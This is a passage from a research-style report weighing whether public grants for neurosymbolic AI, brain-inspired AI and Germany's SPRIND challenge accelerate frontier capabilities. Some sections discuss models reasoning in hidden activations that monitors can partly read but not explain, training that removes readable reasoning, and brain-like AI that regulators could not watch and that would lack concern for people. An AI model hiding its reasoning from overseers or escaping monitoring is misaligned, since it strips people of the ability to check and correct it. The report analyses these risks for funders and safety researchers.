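- Several kernels, some of them by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

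Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work separately on all 175,187 files. Lean lets authors add their own assumptions, so Rubinstein also listed every axiom the proof depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. All the checks finished without errors.

### Did proof checkers make general models better?

This history has two plausible accounts. In one, rewards from symbolic checkers taught general models to reason. In the other, general models improved for different reasons, overtook the specialised hybrids, and now use the checkers as tools.

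*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the strongest case for the checkers. It defines a compound system as one or more AI models working with separate components, such as a search program or a database. In system-to-model innovation, developers learn from a compound system how to train a single model that does the job without the extra parts. One example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined both in one network. After 72 hours of training on 4 specialised chips, it surpassed AlphaGo, which had needed months and 48 chips, and then beat it 100 games to 0.

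Their other main example is closer to language models. Users had found that models answered better when prompted to reason step by step. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to build this habit into o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in 2024. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, which a checker can provide. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it described using programs that compared the model's answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran its code against tests. This was a propose-and-check loop, but with much simpler checkers than Lean.

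The dates also make it unlikely that AlphaProof was the source. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, less than two months after AlphaProof's Olympiad result. Hubert and colleagues did not publish their method until November 2025, after the general models had won gold. Google could have passed the lessons on internally. It said that it used theorem-proving data to train its 2025 model, but not whether the proofs were in Lean.

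Whether neurosymbolic AI deserves credit for reasoning models therefore depends on the definition. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count a language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this is debatable. By that broad definition, the approach has already changed every leading model. But grants for proof assistants then deserve little of the credit, because any programmer could write a script that compares two numbers.

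The record up to 2025 better fits the second account, in which general models overtook the hybrids. For 2026 the two accounts are hard to separate. The models write excellent Lean, and their developers have good reason to train them on proofs that Lean has accepted. The developers have not said publicly whether they did so, or whether it helped with anything besides mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI disclosed neither the procedure nor the failure rate behind its October results. Marcus writes that the company might have taken a step towards general intelligence, or might have exploited Lean and synthetic data in a way that does not work in other fields. A laboratory could settle whether Lean training helps elsewhere by training two copies of a model, only one of them with Lean rewards, and comparing them on law, medicine or planning.

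Schiestle and Imbrie welcome the route from systems to models because it lets people outside the top laboratories contribute to frontier AI. They recommend that the US government give outside researchers access to models and computing power so that more of them can build compound systems. For someone worried about spillover, the same route is how the harm would happen. A university group could publish a system built around an existing model, and the model's developer could then train the next version to use the same technique. Yet their evidence does not show that public grants have had this effect. AlphaGo Zero came from the same company as AlphaGo, and they found no evidence of wide adoption for one of their other cases, a method for combining document search with text generation. Their examples, like the Canadian programme, are successes chosen in hindsight.

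Safety work can spread by the same route. In another case, researchers learned to find and adjust a model's internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They then used the method in training so that a model's progress towards harmful text is interrupted partway. This cut harmful output considerably and made the model only slightly less helpful.

### Marcus's case for public money

Marcus has argued since 2001 that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic reasoning. Language models predict likely words and, in Marcus's view, have no built-in way of checking what they write. When asked how a man and a woman with a boat can cross a river, one chatbot answered that the man should cross, leave the boat behind and swim back, apparently because the question resembled a well-known puzzle about a goat and a cabbage. A symbolic component could compare a claim with known facts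 or follow the rules of a plan.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Marcus used this to argue about funding. He said investors had spent roughly $50 billion on making the same kind of network larger, which had produced an "intellectual monoculture". He compared it to the 1920s, when biologists looked for the gene among proteins and neglected DNA. He therefore wanted the government to bet on other forms of AI that "might be more controllable, might be safer". Marcus is arguing both that funding should be diversified as a hedge and that the alternative is better. Many supporters of other designs also present them as safer (see the discussion of brain-inspired AI).

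Marcus's most direct evidence in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* is a robotics experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. A hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version not included in the training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. But the researchers built it for this kind of task, and a planner that contains a puzzle's rules ought to be good at solving it. Marcus concedes this and says a general system would have to work out for itself what each situation requires.

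Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has objected that logic is incompatible with the way networks learn. Training makes small adjustments, but a logical rule is either satisfied or not. The propose-and-check loop avoids this problem because the network needs only the checker's verdict and never has to learn through the checker itself. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, told *Nature*, in an article that *Scientific American* also carries, that adding hand-made symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". In Sutton's view, general methods that use more computation win in the end. The 2025 Olympiad supports this view, since general models did without the hand-made parts.

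In 2024 Marcus wrote that the current approach had reached a plateau and that language models would never work reliably, but two years later a system built on such a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus replies that the proof needed months of guidance from an expert, as well as Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in business or biology. He compares it to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose victory in 1997 led to little else. He is partly right, since a symbolic checker made the proof's 17 million lines trustworthy. But the system's origin weakens the case for a public programme. This hybrid came from exactly the kind of company that Marcus accused of ignoring hybrids, which suggests that the laboratories adopt symbolic tools once those tools are useful to them.

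### A more reliable reasoner is also a more capable one

Even if Marcus is right about reliability, greater reliability is a further problem for a funder concerned about faster AI, because it lets systems do more. Suppose a system gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, and the task has 10,000 steps. Without checks, its chance of finishing with no mistake is about 1 in 22,000. If a checker catches each wrong step at once, the system can retry that step, and it needs about 10,010 attempts in total to finish. The checker doesn't make the model cleverer, but it lets the model do work that would otherwise be practically impossible. Leading laboratories most want their agents to do long tasks like this.

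Supporters of neurosymbolic AI themselves expect it to advance capabilities. D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, presents it both as a remedy for unreliable AI and as "the road to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities). According to an article from City St George's, University of London, it would also make training more efficient by reducing the enormous amount of data required. Marcus wrote in 2024 that AGI cannot be reached without it. If that is true, grants for neurosymbolic research speed up the arrival of AGI more than almost any other grants could, and the principle of differential technology development would count against them unless the safety gain is large.

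The safety gain is partly real. A checker lets people trust the output of a system they do not trust or understand, as the Riemann proof shows. Developers can also use proof assistants to show that software meets its specification, and a model rewarded only for checked proofs gets no reward for bluffing. But none of this makes the system's aims safer, since a plan can be proved to achieve a bad goal. Belle and Marcus accept that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. They also report that networks trained to respect a logical rule sometimes break it afterwards.

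Checking a proof does not make its reasoning easy to follow either. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove and that only the Lean code establishes. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding and that this one does not. For safety, this means that a symbolic component can guarantee a result without giving overseers any insight into how the model found it.

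How much a grant in this area would speed up the frontier depends on whether Marcus is right that the laboratories are stuck without a new kind of neurosymbolic hybrid. If he is wrong, a successful public programme might double the efficiency of training in mathematical reasoning, with a quarter of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) carrying over to general ability and a 10% chance that the laboratories would otherwise have found nothing as good. With algorithms and computing power together improving 25-fold a year, advanced AI would then arrive about 2 days sooner. If he is right, a successful programme might bring a tenfold gain that carries over in full, with an 80% chance that nobody else would have found it, and advanced AI would arrive about seven months sooner. All these inputs are illustrative, but the larger figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that the laboratories were already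 combining language models with Lean in 2026.

The effect also depends on what the money buys. The laboratories already build better networks for proposing proof steps, and a published improvement would go straight into their models. Formal statements vetted by experts are scarcer. The Riemann proof was convincing within a day partly because mathematicians had already agreed on what Mathlib's statement meant. Companies can train on vetted statements too, but AlphaProof learned from 80 million rough ones, so a few thousand more would add little to a model's ability, though they could help people much more in checking its work.

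## Brain-inspired AI and the dispute over neuroscience funding

The seven-month estimate for neurosymbolic research was based on the assumption that the laboratories were stuck and that a new design would restart their progress. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects a more extreme change. The human brain uses about as much power as a light bulb, which he takes as a sign that somebody will eventually find a far more efficient kind of AI. Many supporters of brain-inspired AI agree, and think governments should therefore fund the search. The prospect alarms Byrnes, though he still wants more money for one branch of neuroscience.

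### How a small project could overtake the large ones

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that researchers will sooner or later find it. The cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, has roughly 100 million repeating units of similar structure, and Byrnes regards it as one general-purpose learning algorithm that starts out random and improves with experience. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into the genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets using this one design, without modification.

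Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would need only about one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. That would be less than a thousandth of the computation developers used on language models in 2022. He does not defend the figure in the essay, and it rests on his opinions about what the brain computes.

Byrnes expects little work to remain once a brain-like system does anything impressive. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing, and he expects that approach to level off near what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out its understanding for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. It would look worse than a language model for years, and by the time it could do something that language models cannot, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then give it more neurons, run it faster and copy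 it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look through some 100,000 papers on how the brain does it. Byrnes estimates that the remaining work would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, spread over two years or less. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which language models need millions of person-years to make the same progress.

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people around the world could train a superintelligence, and regulators could no longer address the worst risks by watching a few companies with huge data centres. Small public grants would also matter more than their size suggests, because Byrnes thinks progress toward such a system depends mainly on researchers experimenting with toy models and publishing the results, which a modest university grant can fund.

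### Objections to the argument

One of the four objections Byrnes answers is that somebody would already have found a much better design if one existed. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare, but points to a few, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize, and adds that a hard problem can have an elegant solution.

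Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes disagrees without arguing the point, and says the world will find out quite soon. Others object that a new design would just be another variety of machine learning. He replies that varieties differ enormously in what they can do with a given amount of computation and in how hard they are to make safe.

The last objection is that language models will discover the new design themselves, so it will arrive as part of the progress people already expect. Byrnes expects them to remain research aids, like a search engine or a programming tool. The evidence since then is against him. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, and in November, under an expert's guidance, it found the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that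 AI models combine known parts but invent no new ones gives him some support.

Critical commenters on the essay raised a more serious problem. One argued that a weaker, less efficient version of any new design would come first. Somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make progress smoother by combining the design with language models or training it on human writing. Go programs took many years to go from amateur to champion level, and the commenter estimated that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human play to play far beyond the best human's. Another commenter noted that evolution can only keep changes that are useful in themselves, so the brain might combine, say, twenty separate innovations,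 each of which researchers would have to work out.

Byrnes replied that early versions would not serve as a warning, because nobody pays attention to a system that does less than existing language models. He also doubts that imitation would help, because a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to repeat it.

Neither side has much evidence, but their disagreement affects how a funder should monitor its grants. If the critics are right, a brain-like design would improve in visible steps, and a funder who followed Nielsen's advice to review each line of work repeatedly would catch the danger. The same funder would see only harmless toy models until it was nearly too late if Byrnes is right.

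### Rivals to language models in the language of safety

Public campaigns against advanced AI mostly concern language models. According to Byrnes, this helps researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful, because they can say they dislike language models too. He writes that almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness", "adaptability" and "interpretability". Byrnes believes these researchers are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince their colleagues and government regulators as they have convinced themselves.

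This is one person's impression of a field, backed by links to a few cases, but it fits some of the arguments for public money, including Marcus's hope that other forms of AI might prove more controllable. The words are also ambiguous. A robust system, for example, keeps working in unfamiliar conditions, which makes accidents less likely and the system useful for more tasks. A funder could ask applicants whether a company would want the property even if it cared nothing about safety. If so, companies have their own reasons to develop it, and a grant is likely to speed up capabilities along with whatever safety it brings.

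### The learning part and the steering part

Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AI safe. His research relies on dividing the brain into two parts, which he calls the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem in *Two subsystems*, part of an online course he revised in January 2026.

The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex. Like an untrained neural network, it begins by producing random, useless output and improves through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, at the base of the brain. The genome specifies its circuits in advance, and they encode many particular rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold or feeling hungry when short of food.

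The steering subsystem also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem, which explains how animals with similar learning machinery can behave very differently. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward earning others' respect. Similarly, one machine-learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game its developers reward it for winning.

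The visual cortex and the brainstem process vision separately. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which may be a bird. The genome cannot attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because no one can predict which cells there will learn to recognise birds. The brainstem therefore has its own simple bird detector, connected directly to the circuit for running away.

Byrnes sorts the drives that a steering subsystem could contain into three groups.

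| Drives | Examples | Do people have them? | Would a brain-like AI have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that general intelligence probably requires | Curiosity; perhaps an urge to attend to human speech | Yes | Yes, or it would not work |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, fear of spiders | Usually; some sociopaths seem to lack social instincts | Only if researchers learn how they work and developers add them |
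| Anything else a programmer might choose | Increasing a company's bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

Byrnes therefore expects that, unless someone intervenes, developers will build a highly intelligent system with no concern for anyone. A drive to do what the human supervisor wants would be an obvious choice for the bottom row, but he says nobody knows how to implement it.

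### Why Byrnes favours mapping the brain

Byrnes argues that whether neuroscience is dangerous or helpful depends on the order of its discoveries. If researchers understand the cortex first, they will have a powerful learning algorithm without knowing how to give it human kindness. He would like them to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem a very long time before the cortex, so that this knowledge is ready when the algorithm is developed. He thinks the field is doing the opposite, because nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and a few other learning regions. The cortex is also easier to understand because its structure is so uniform.

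So he would rather see progress on the cortex slow down. Yet he supports connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect to each other, because he expects it to help much more with the steering part than with the cortex. Experience determines most of the connections in an adult cortex, so a map of them is like a list of a trained network's parameters, from which researchers can learn little about the training procedure. Neuroscientists also already have a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and probably hundreds of thousands of papers on how the cortex is built.

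The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small circuits, each with its own function and wiring. Researchers rarely trace one unless it matters for a well-known disease, so they know a lot about the hunger circuits connected with obesity. Cheap maps would reveal the rest, though researchers would still have to interpret them and run experiments. Byrnes has heard enough from people in the field to hope for complete maps of a primate brain in the 2020s and a human brain in the 2030s, if all goes well.

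Byrnes's proposal applies differential technology development within a single field, and it is unusually specific about which discoveries should come first. One weakness is that the steering subsystem also contains drives that general intelligence probably requires, such as curiosity, as the first row of the table shows. A laboratory that learned how a baby's brainstem directs attention towards speech and faces might be able to train ordinary models on less data. So some of the knowledge Byrnes wants first would count as a capabilities advance.

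The other weakness is that a funder who pays for better mapping tools does not control what others map with them. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research office, paid for the map of mouse cortex through its Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks programme. The programme aimed to improve machine learning by working out the brain's algorithms, the discovery Byrnes least wants to hasten. It began in 2016, and none of the commercial designs described earlier in connection with state-space models derives from it. That fits his claim that maps of the cortex reveal little about how it learns, although a single programme is weak evidence.

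### Marblestone's case and the NeuroAI roadmap

Adam Marblestone, who heads the non-profit Convergent Research, offers a more hopeful version of the same idea in an essay for Asterisk. Modern AI needs an architecture, a rule for learning from errors, and a signal that defines what counts as an error. Marblestone thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two, but that the training signal remains poorly explored. Evolution, by contrast, gave animals many specialised signals that teach them useful things long before survival or reproduction could.

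The essay's main puzzle is how fixed circuits can respond to ideas they did not evolve to recognize. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning part of the brain contains circuits called Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one reaction of the steering part, such as laughing or flinching, from the thoughts in the rest of the brain. A baby laughs when a tickle seems slightly dangerous but basically safe. The laughter assessor gradually learns which more abstract situations have the same mixture, so an adult laughs at a joke.

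Marblestone cites some evidence that fits the theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory expects most of the inherited detail. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of their learning centre. These results show that animals have many teaching signals, but do not confirm the assessors. He says the theory is far from validated in its details, and that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He has an interest in that conclusion, since his organisation, Convergent Research, helped launch E11 Bio, a brain-mapping organisation.

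The benefit for safety would be a method for making a learning machine care about people. Marblestone warns against overselling this, because a method that works in a human brain might fail in a superintelligence. He also acknowledges that the theory would have little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap that Marblestone co-wrote, covers a wider range of research. It starts from the observation that people are the only known agents with general intelligence and mostly explore safely, cooperate and cope with unfamiliar situations. It proposes imitating the brain's internal representations and architecture, training models on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to look inside artificial networks. It also proposes developing robust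 artificial senses and movement, and building larger versions of designs inspired by human cognition.

These proposals carry very different spillover risks. Methods for inspecting networks mostly help people understand systems that already exist. Scaling up a new design based on human cognition is capabilities research even when its purpose is safety, and is close to what Byrnes fears. A government that adopted the roadmap as a single programme would fund both, so it would have to judge each proposal separately.

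### Whole brain emulation and Bostrom's warning

The same question came up earlier about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Some people concerned about AI risk hoped it would arrive before other forms of advanced AI, because an emulated person would have human motives and people would know roughly what to expect of it.

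Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this hope has a flaw. Emulation requires better knowledge of how the brain works, and that knowledge may be enough to build AI that uses the brain's methods without copying a particular person's brain. Such AI would not need a complete scan, so it would probably arrive before emulation. Bostrom called this kind of link between two technologies "technology coupling". A programme that pursued emulation as the safest outcome could therefore produce brain-inspired AI instead, which Bostrom feared might be the most dangerous type of all because it would copy enough of the brain to be powerful but not enough to be humane.

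Even if emulation came first, a second dangerous transition would follow when the emulated people or someone else built artificial superintelligence. Bostrom therefore thought promoting emulation made sense mainly for people who are very pessimistic about controlling AI, are not too worried about brain-inspired AI or the second transition, and expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

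Byrnes agrees that brain-like AI would probably arrive before brain emulation, since anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build something simpler sooner. But he argues that brain maps could narrow the gap. If a complete map of a human brain already existed when researchers worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might follow almost at once. With great secrecy and some luck, emulations might exist for a few years before brain-like AI.

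He lists several ways emulation could fail. Brains may store information in gene expression or elsewhere outside the connections. A chip may need to arrange memories so differently from neurons that some are lost. An adult brain has also adapted to one body and might work badly without it. He therefore treats emulation as an option worth keeping open and bases his support for connectomics mainly on the steering part.

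### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small model that appeared in June 2025, looked like the start of the scenario Byrnes describes. According to Fortune (2025), two students, William Chen and Guan Wang, developed it at a brain-inspired intelligence laboratory of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their company, Sapient, released the model, but Tsinghua is a public university, so public money presumably supported the laboratory.

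HRM has two recurrent modules that imitate brain regions working at different speeds. The slow module holds the overall plan, while the fast one works on details and updates several times for each update of the slow one. After each round, the model produces a complete answer, without writing out any reasoning in words, and decides whether to stop or run another round.

Sapient's model had only 27 million parameters and reportedly solved 41% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Sapient trained the model on about 1,000 tasks and no text, while leading language models with thousands of times as many parameters had difficulty with such puzzles.

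ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI test, checked HRM's result. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden tasks, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time.

- A plain transformer of the same size, in place of the two modules, came within about five percentage points of HRM.
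- Letting the model revise its answer once during training, compared with not at all, added 13 points. Going from one round to eight doubled the score.
- Training only on the example pairs from the 400 tasks in the evaluation, without the other 560 tasks, still gave 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from learning those particular tasks.

The last result matters most for the worry about general intelligence. HRM learns each puzzle's rule during training and stores it under an identification number for that puzzle, rather than working out the rule from a new puzzle's examples. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle whose number was not in its training data. This was not cheating, because training did not include the answers used to score the model, but HRM is far from a system that can work anything out for itself.

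Later studies reached similar conclusions about HRM's brain-inspired structure. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a version without the slow module did about as well as the full model, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) concludes that the two-module structure is not the main cause of HRM's performance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with other designs on very hard Sudoku puzzles. Models that revised their answers repeatedly did far better than those that answered in one pass, but an ordinary transformer that looped over a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

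An even smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, drops the separate modules. Its paper won the $50,000 top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. The model has the same limitation. When *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) replaced the puzzle's number with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero.

The useful idea was repeated revision, which researchers had tried in transformers years earlier. The analogy with the brain contributed little, and a laboratory could adopt the revision loop without any neuroscience. This gives funders a reason to discount the label "brain-inspired" when they assess applicants' promises of a breakthrough or critics' fears of one.

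HRM's design raises a safety concern because the model reasons entirely in hidden activations, as Korbak and colleagues feared future models might. Rodrigues and Kang found that simple detectors could read some information from these hidden states, such as whether the current Sudoku solution broke a rule, with about 90% accuracy. But deleting the patterns the detectors used reduced the model's performance no more than deleting random ones. An overseer could therefore find readable information in such a model and still not know how it reaches its answers.

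### A forecast of GPT-4 in miniature

Around the end of July 2025, before ARC Prize published its analysis, a writer using the name testingthewaters posted *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*. HRM was one of several projects that aimed to build models that learn continuously, as people do, instead of learning once and then staying fixed. The post gave a roughly 75% chance that this line of research would produce a model with the following properties before 1 February 2026.

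- Its developers would not adapt an existing transformer or copy the abilities of a larger model.
- It would follow from the research described in the post.
- Its language ability would equal or exceed that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.
- It would have between a tenth and a hundredth of GPT-4's parameters, or fewer.

The main argument was efficiency. HRM had thousands of times fewer parameters than the language models it beat, so a large advantage would remain even if most of it disappeared at scale. One sceptical commenter noted that AlphaZero's network was about as small as HRM, and nobody took its skill at Go as a sign that it could learn language. Another sceptic pointed out that ordinary open models with about 70 billion parameters already matched GPT-4 and might be small enough to qualify, so the difficult condition was that the model come from this research. A reader's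 prediction market on a similar question stood at 12%, and later at 9%.

One reader objected that if the writer could tell which designs would scale, publishing the list in the post would help developers. The writer answered that the papers were already famous. The objection also applies to any agency that assesses spillover risk in public, since developers could use a report naming the most dangerous proposals to find the most promising ones.

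After ARC Prize's analysis and the release of GPT-5, the writer called the prediction less likely but remained concerned about this kind of research. *2025 in AI predictions*, a round-up from 2 January 2026, marked the forecast false a month before its deadline, and the compiler corrected the entry after the writer protested. But the writer's own list of recent papers contained nothing at the level of GPT-4, and the deadline passed without a model that met the conditions.

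Sapient applied HRM to language in May 2026, about three months late. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters, trained in 46 hours on 16 high-end chips for about $1,500. The model performed about as well as open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which by the paper's estimate took 96 to 432 times as much computation to train.

Most of this gain came from the training setup rather than the architecture. Ordinary models learn to predict every word of a text. HRM-Text trained only on question-answer pairs, predicted only the answers, and had access to the whole question at once. Wang and colleagues also tested these changes on a standard transformer, using the same amount of computation each time.

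| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer, predicting only the answers | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| Transformer, also seeing the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM-Text, with both changes | 60.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4, as OpenAI reported in 2023 | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The new architecture accounts for about 8 of the 20 points gained in general knowledge and 9 of the 36 in mathematics. HRM-Text also beat a transformer that had three times as many parameters and used slightly more computation. But HRM-Text remained well below GPT-4, especially in knowledge. It also does not learn continuously, and it can hold only 4,096 tokens of a conversation in memory.

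The cost comparison also overstates the model's advantage. Its training data included synthetic answers and reasoning examples that larger AI systems helped produce, and the $1,500 excludes the computation used to produce them. Much of the rest came from FLAN, a collection of exercises that includes training questions from several of the tests on which Wang and colleagues compared the models. They found little sign that leaked test questions had raised the scores, but training on the same kinds of question would help even without a leak.

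HRM-Text makes the concern about hidden reasoning more practical. Its modules have 16 layers each, and the model passes through them eight times per token, so it performs 128 consecutive layers of computation before writing each one. Wang and colleagues also deleted the written-out thinking from their training examples so that the model would rely on its internal computation. If laboratories adopted HRM-Text, both its cheaper training and its less readable reasoning would be bad for safety.

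### If language models get there first

Many AI researchers doubt that studying the brain will give them many more useful ideas. Marblestone describes how their view changed. In 2013, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games replayed stored experiences, as the brain's hippocampus appears to, and learned from the gap between expected and actual rewards, as some dopamine neurons do. By about 2020, the field had largely accepted Sutton's argument for general methods and more computation. The transformer, which then became the dominant architecture, draws little on neuroscience.

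A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that researchers have already found the simple core of intelligence. Several quite different architectures, including Mamba, perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that scale and data, rather than design, limit performance. The commenter also quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". On this view, a public programme to understand the cortex would rediscover what companies already use.

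Byrnes disagrees, and thinks the steady gains of language models are a poor guide to any other approach. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he published in February 2026, collects three estimates that put the yearly gain in efficiency at roughly three- to fourfold. In a note he added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July, he argues that to the extent such gains are real, they come from language models' heavy use of data and computing power, which a brain-like design would not share.

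The state of AI at the end of 2026 favours his opponents, since language models have kept improving in the areas where he expected them to remain mere tools. He expects the new design to arrive between 2030 and 2050, and hopes for a map of the human brain in the 2030s. If language models lead to superintelligence before 2030, neuroscience grants made today will have almost no effect on when it arrives.

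Suppose he is right, the brain-like design is 15 years away, finding it takes a fixed amount of research, and a public programme adds 1% to the world's effort on the cortex throughout. The design would then arrive roughly 54 days sooner. If there is a 10% chance that he is right about where AI is heading, the expected effect is about 5 days. Connectomics would have a smaller effect if, as he argues, it helps only slightly with the cortex. If it is a tenth as useful, the expected effect is about half a day.

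These inputs are invented, but the 10% matters less to the choice than it seems. If language models lead to advanced AI first, the harm from speeding up brain-like AI disappears, and so does most of the benefit from knowing how to give it human kindness. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm therefore depends mainly on which research is funded. A programme that maps the hypothalamus does well by this measure and one that looks for the cortex's learning algorithm does badly, however likely brain-like AI is.

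In either case, the research could still have medical uses. Marblestone suggests that addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder may partly be failures of the brain's steering signals. Maps of the circuits that produce those signals could help patients even if nobody builds brain-like AI.

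## Germany's Next Frontier AI Challenge

The Next Frontier AI Challenge is a €125 million competition run by SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation. It is meant to create three European laboratories that can compete with the leaders in the United States and China. In an early description of the plan, SPRIND aimed to do this by 2032 at the latest. The agency wants unconventional AI designs to be working by 2028, whereas brain maps may not affect AI before the 2030s.

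SPRIND is paying for an advance in general AI ability, so such an advance would be an intended result of this programme rather than a side effect. If everything goes to plan, the three new laboratories will advance the frontier themselves. Even if they fail as companies, their discoveries could still advance it if existing laboratories adopt them.

### Three stages and ten teams

SPRIND, a Leipzig company owned by the federal government, funds the teams through pre-commercial procurement, a European arrangement in which a public body buys research from several competing suppliers and drops the weaker ones along the way. The teams give up no equity in return. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), a set of slides for applicants, lists the funding amounts and milestones.

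| Stage | Ends | Teams | Maximum per team | Total | Main milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 months) | February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million | First evidence for the idea; models or code that hint at gains from scale |
| 2 (8 months) | October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million | Production-ready engineering; first "technical secrets", worth a 5- to 10-fold gain |
| 3 (9 months) | July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | A working prototype; several secrets in use; documents ready for large investors |

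A team that completes all three stages receives up to €26.5 million, more than ten times what CIFAR first committed to its whole neural network programme. In autumn 2028 SPRIND will help each winner try to raise about €1 billion from public and private investors. This money is not part of the budget, and SPRIND does not guarantee it. If all three winners raised that much, the total would be 24 times the cost of the Challenge.

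SPRIND (2026) named the ten teams on 17 July, from applicants in more than 30 countries. Three teams are German, two each are British, French and Swiss, and one is Italian. Some are spinouts from Oxford, ETH Zurich, St. Gallen and Tübingen, and some founders used to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. All ten are in the first stage until February, so nobody can judge their results yet.

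### What the rules favour

To qualify, a team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement on one essential measure, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to learn continuously. SPRIND explains this requirement with an S-curve, on which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off until a successor starts a new curve, and it wants teams to develop that successor. The early description of the challenge allowed teams to optimise and scale existing designs, but by May 2026 SPRIND had ruled out copies of established models, small improvements to transformers, and modest savings such as storing parameters with fewer digits.

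This rule excludes the results that laboratories could copy most easily, which they would also soon find themselves. The remaining projects are unlikely to succeed but would have large effects if they did. By the earlier estimate, a tenfold gain in training efficiency would bring advanced AI about 8.6 months sooner, before any discount.

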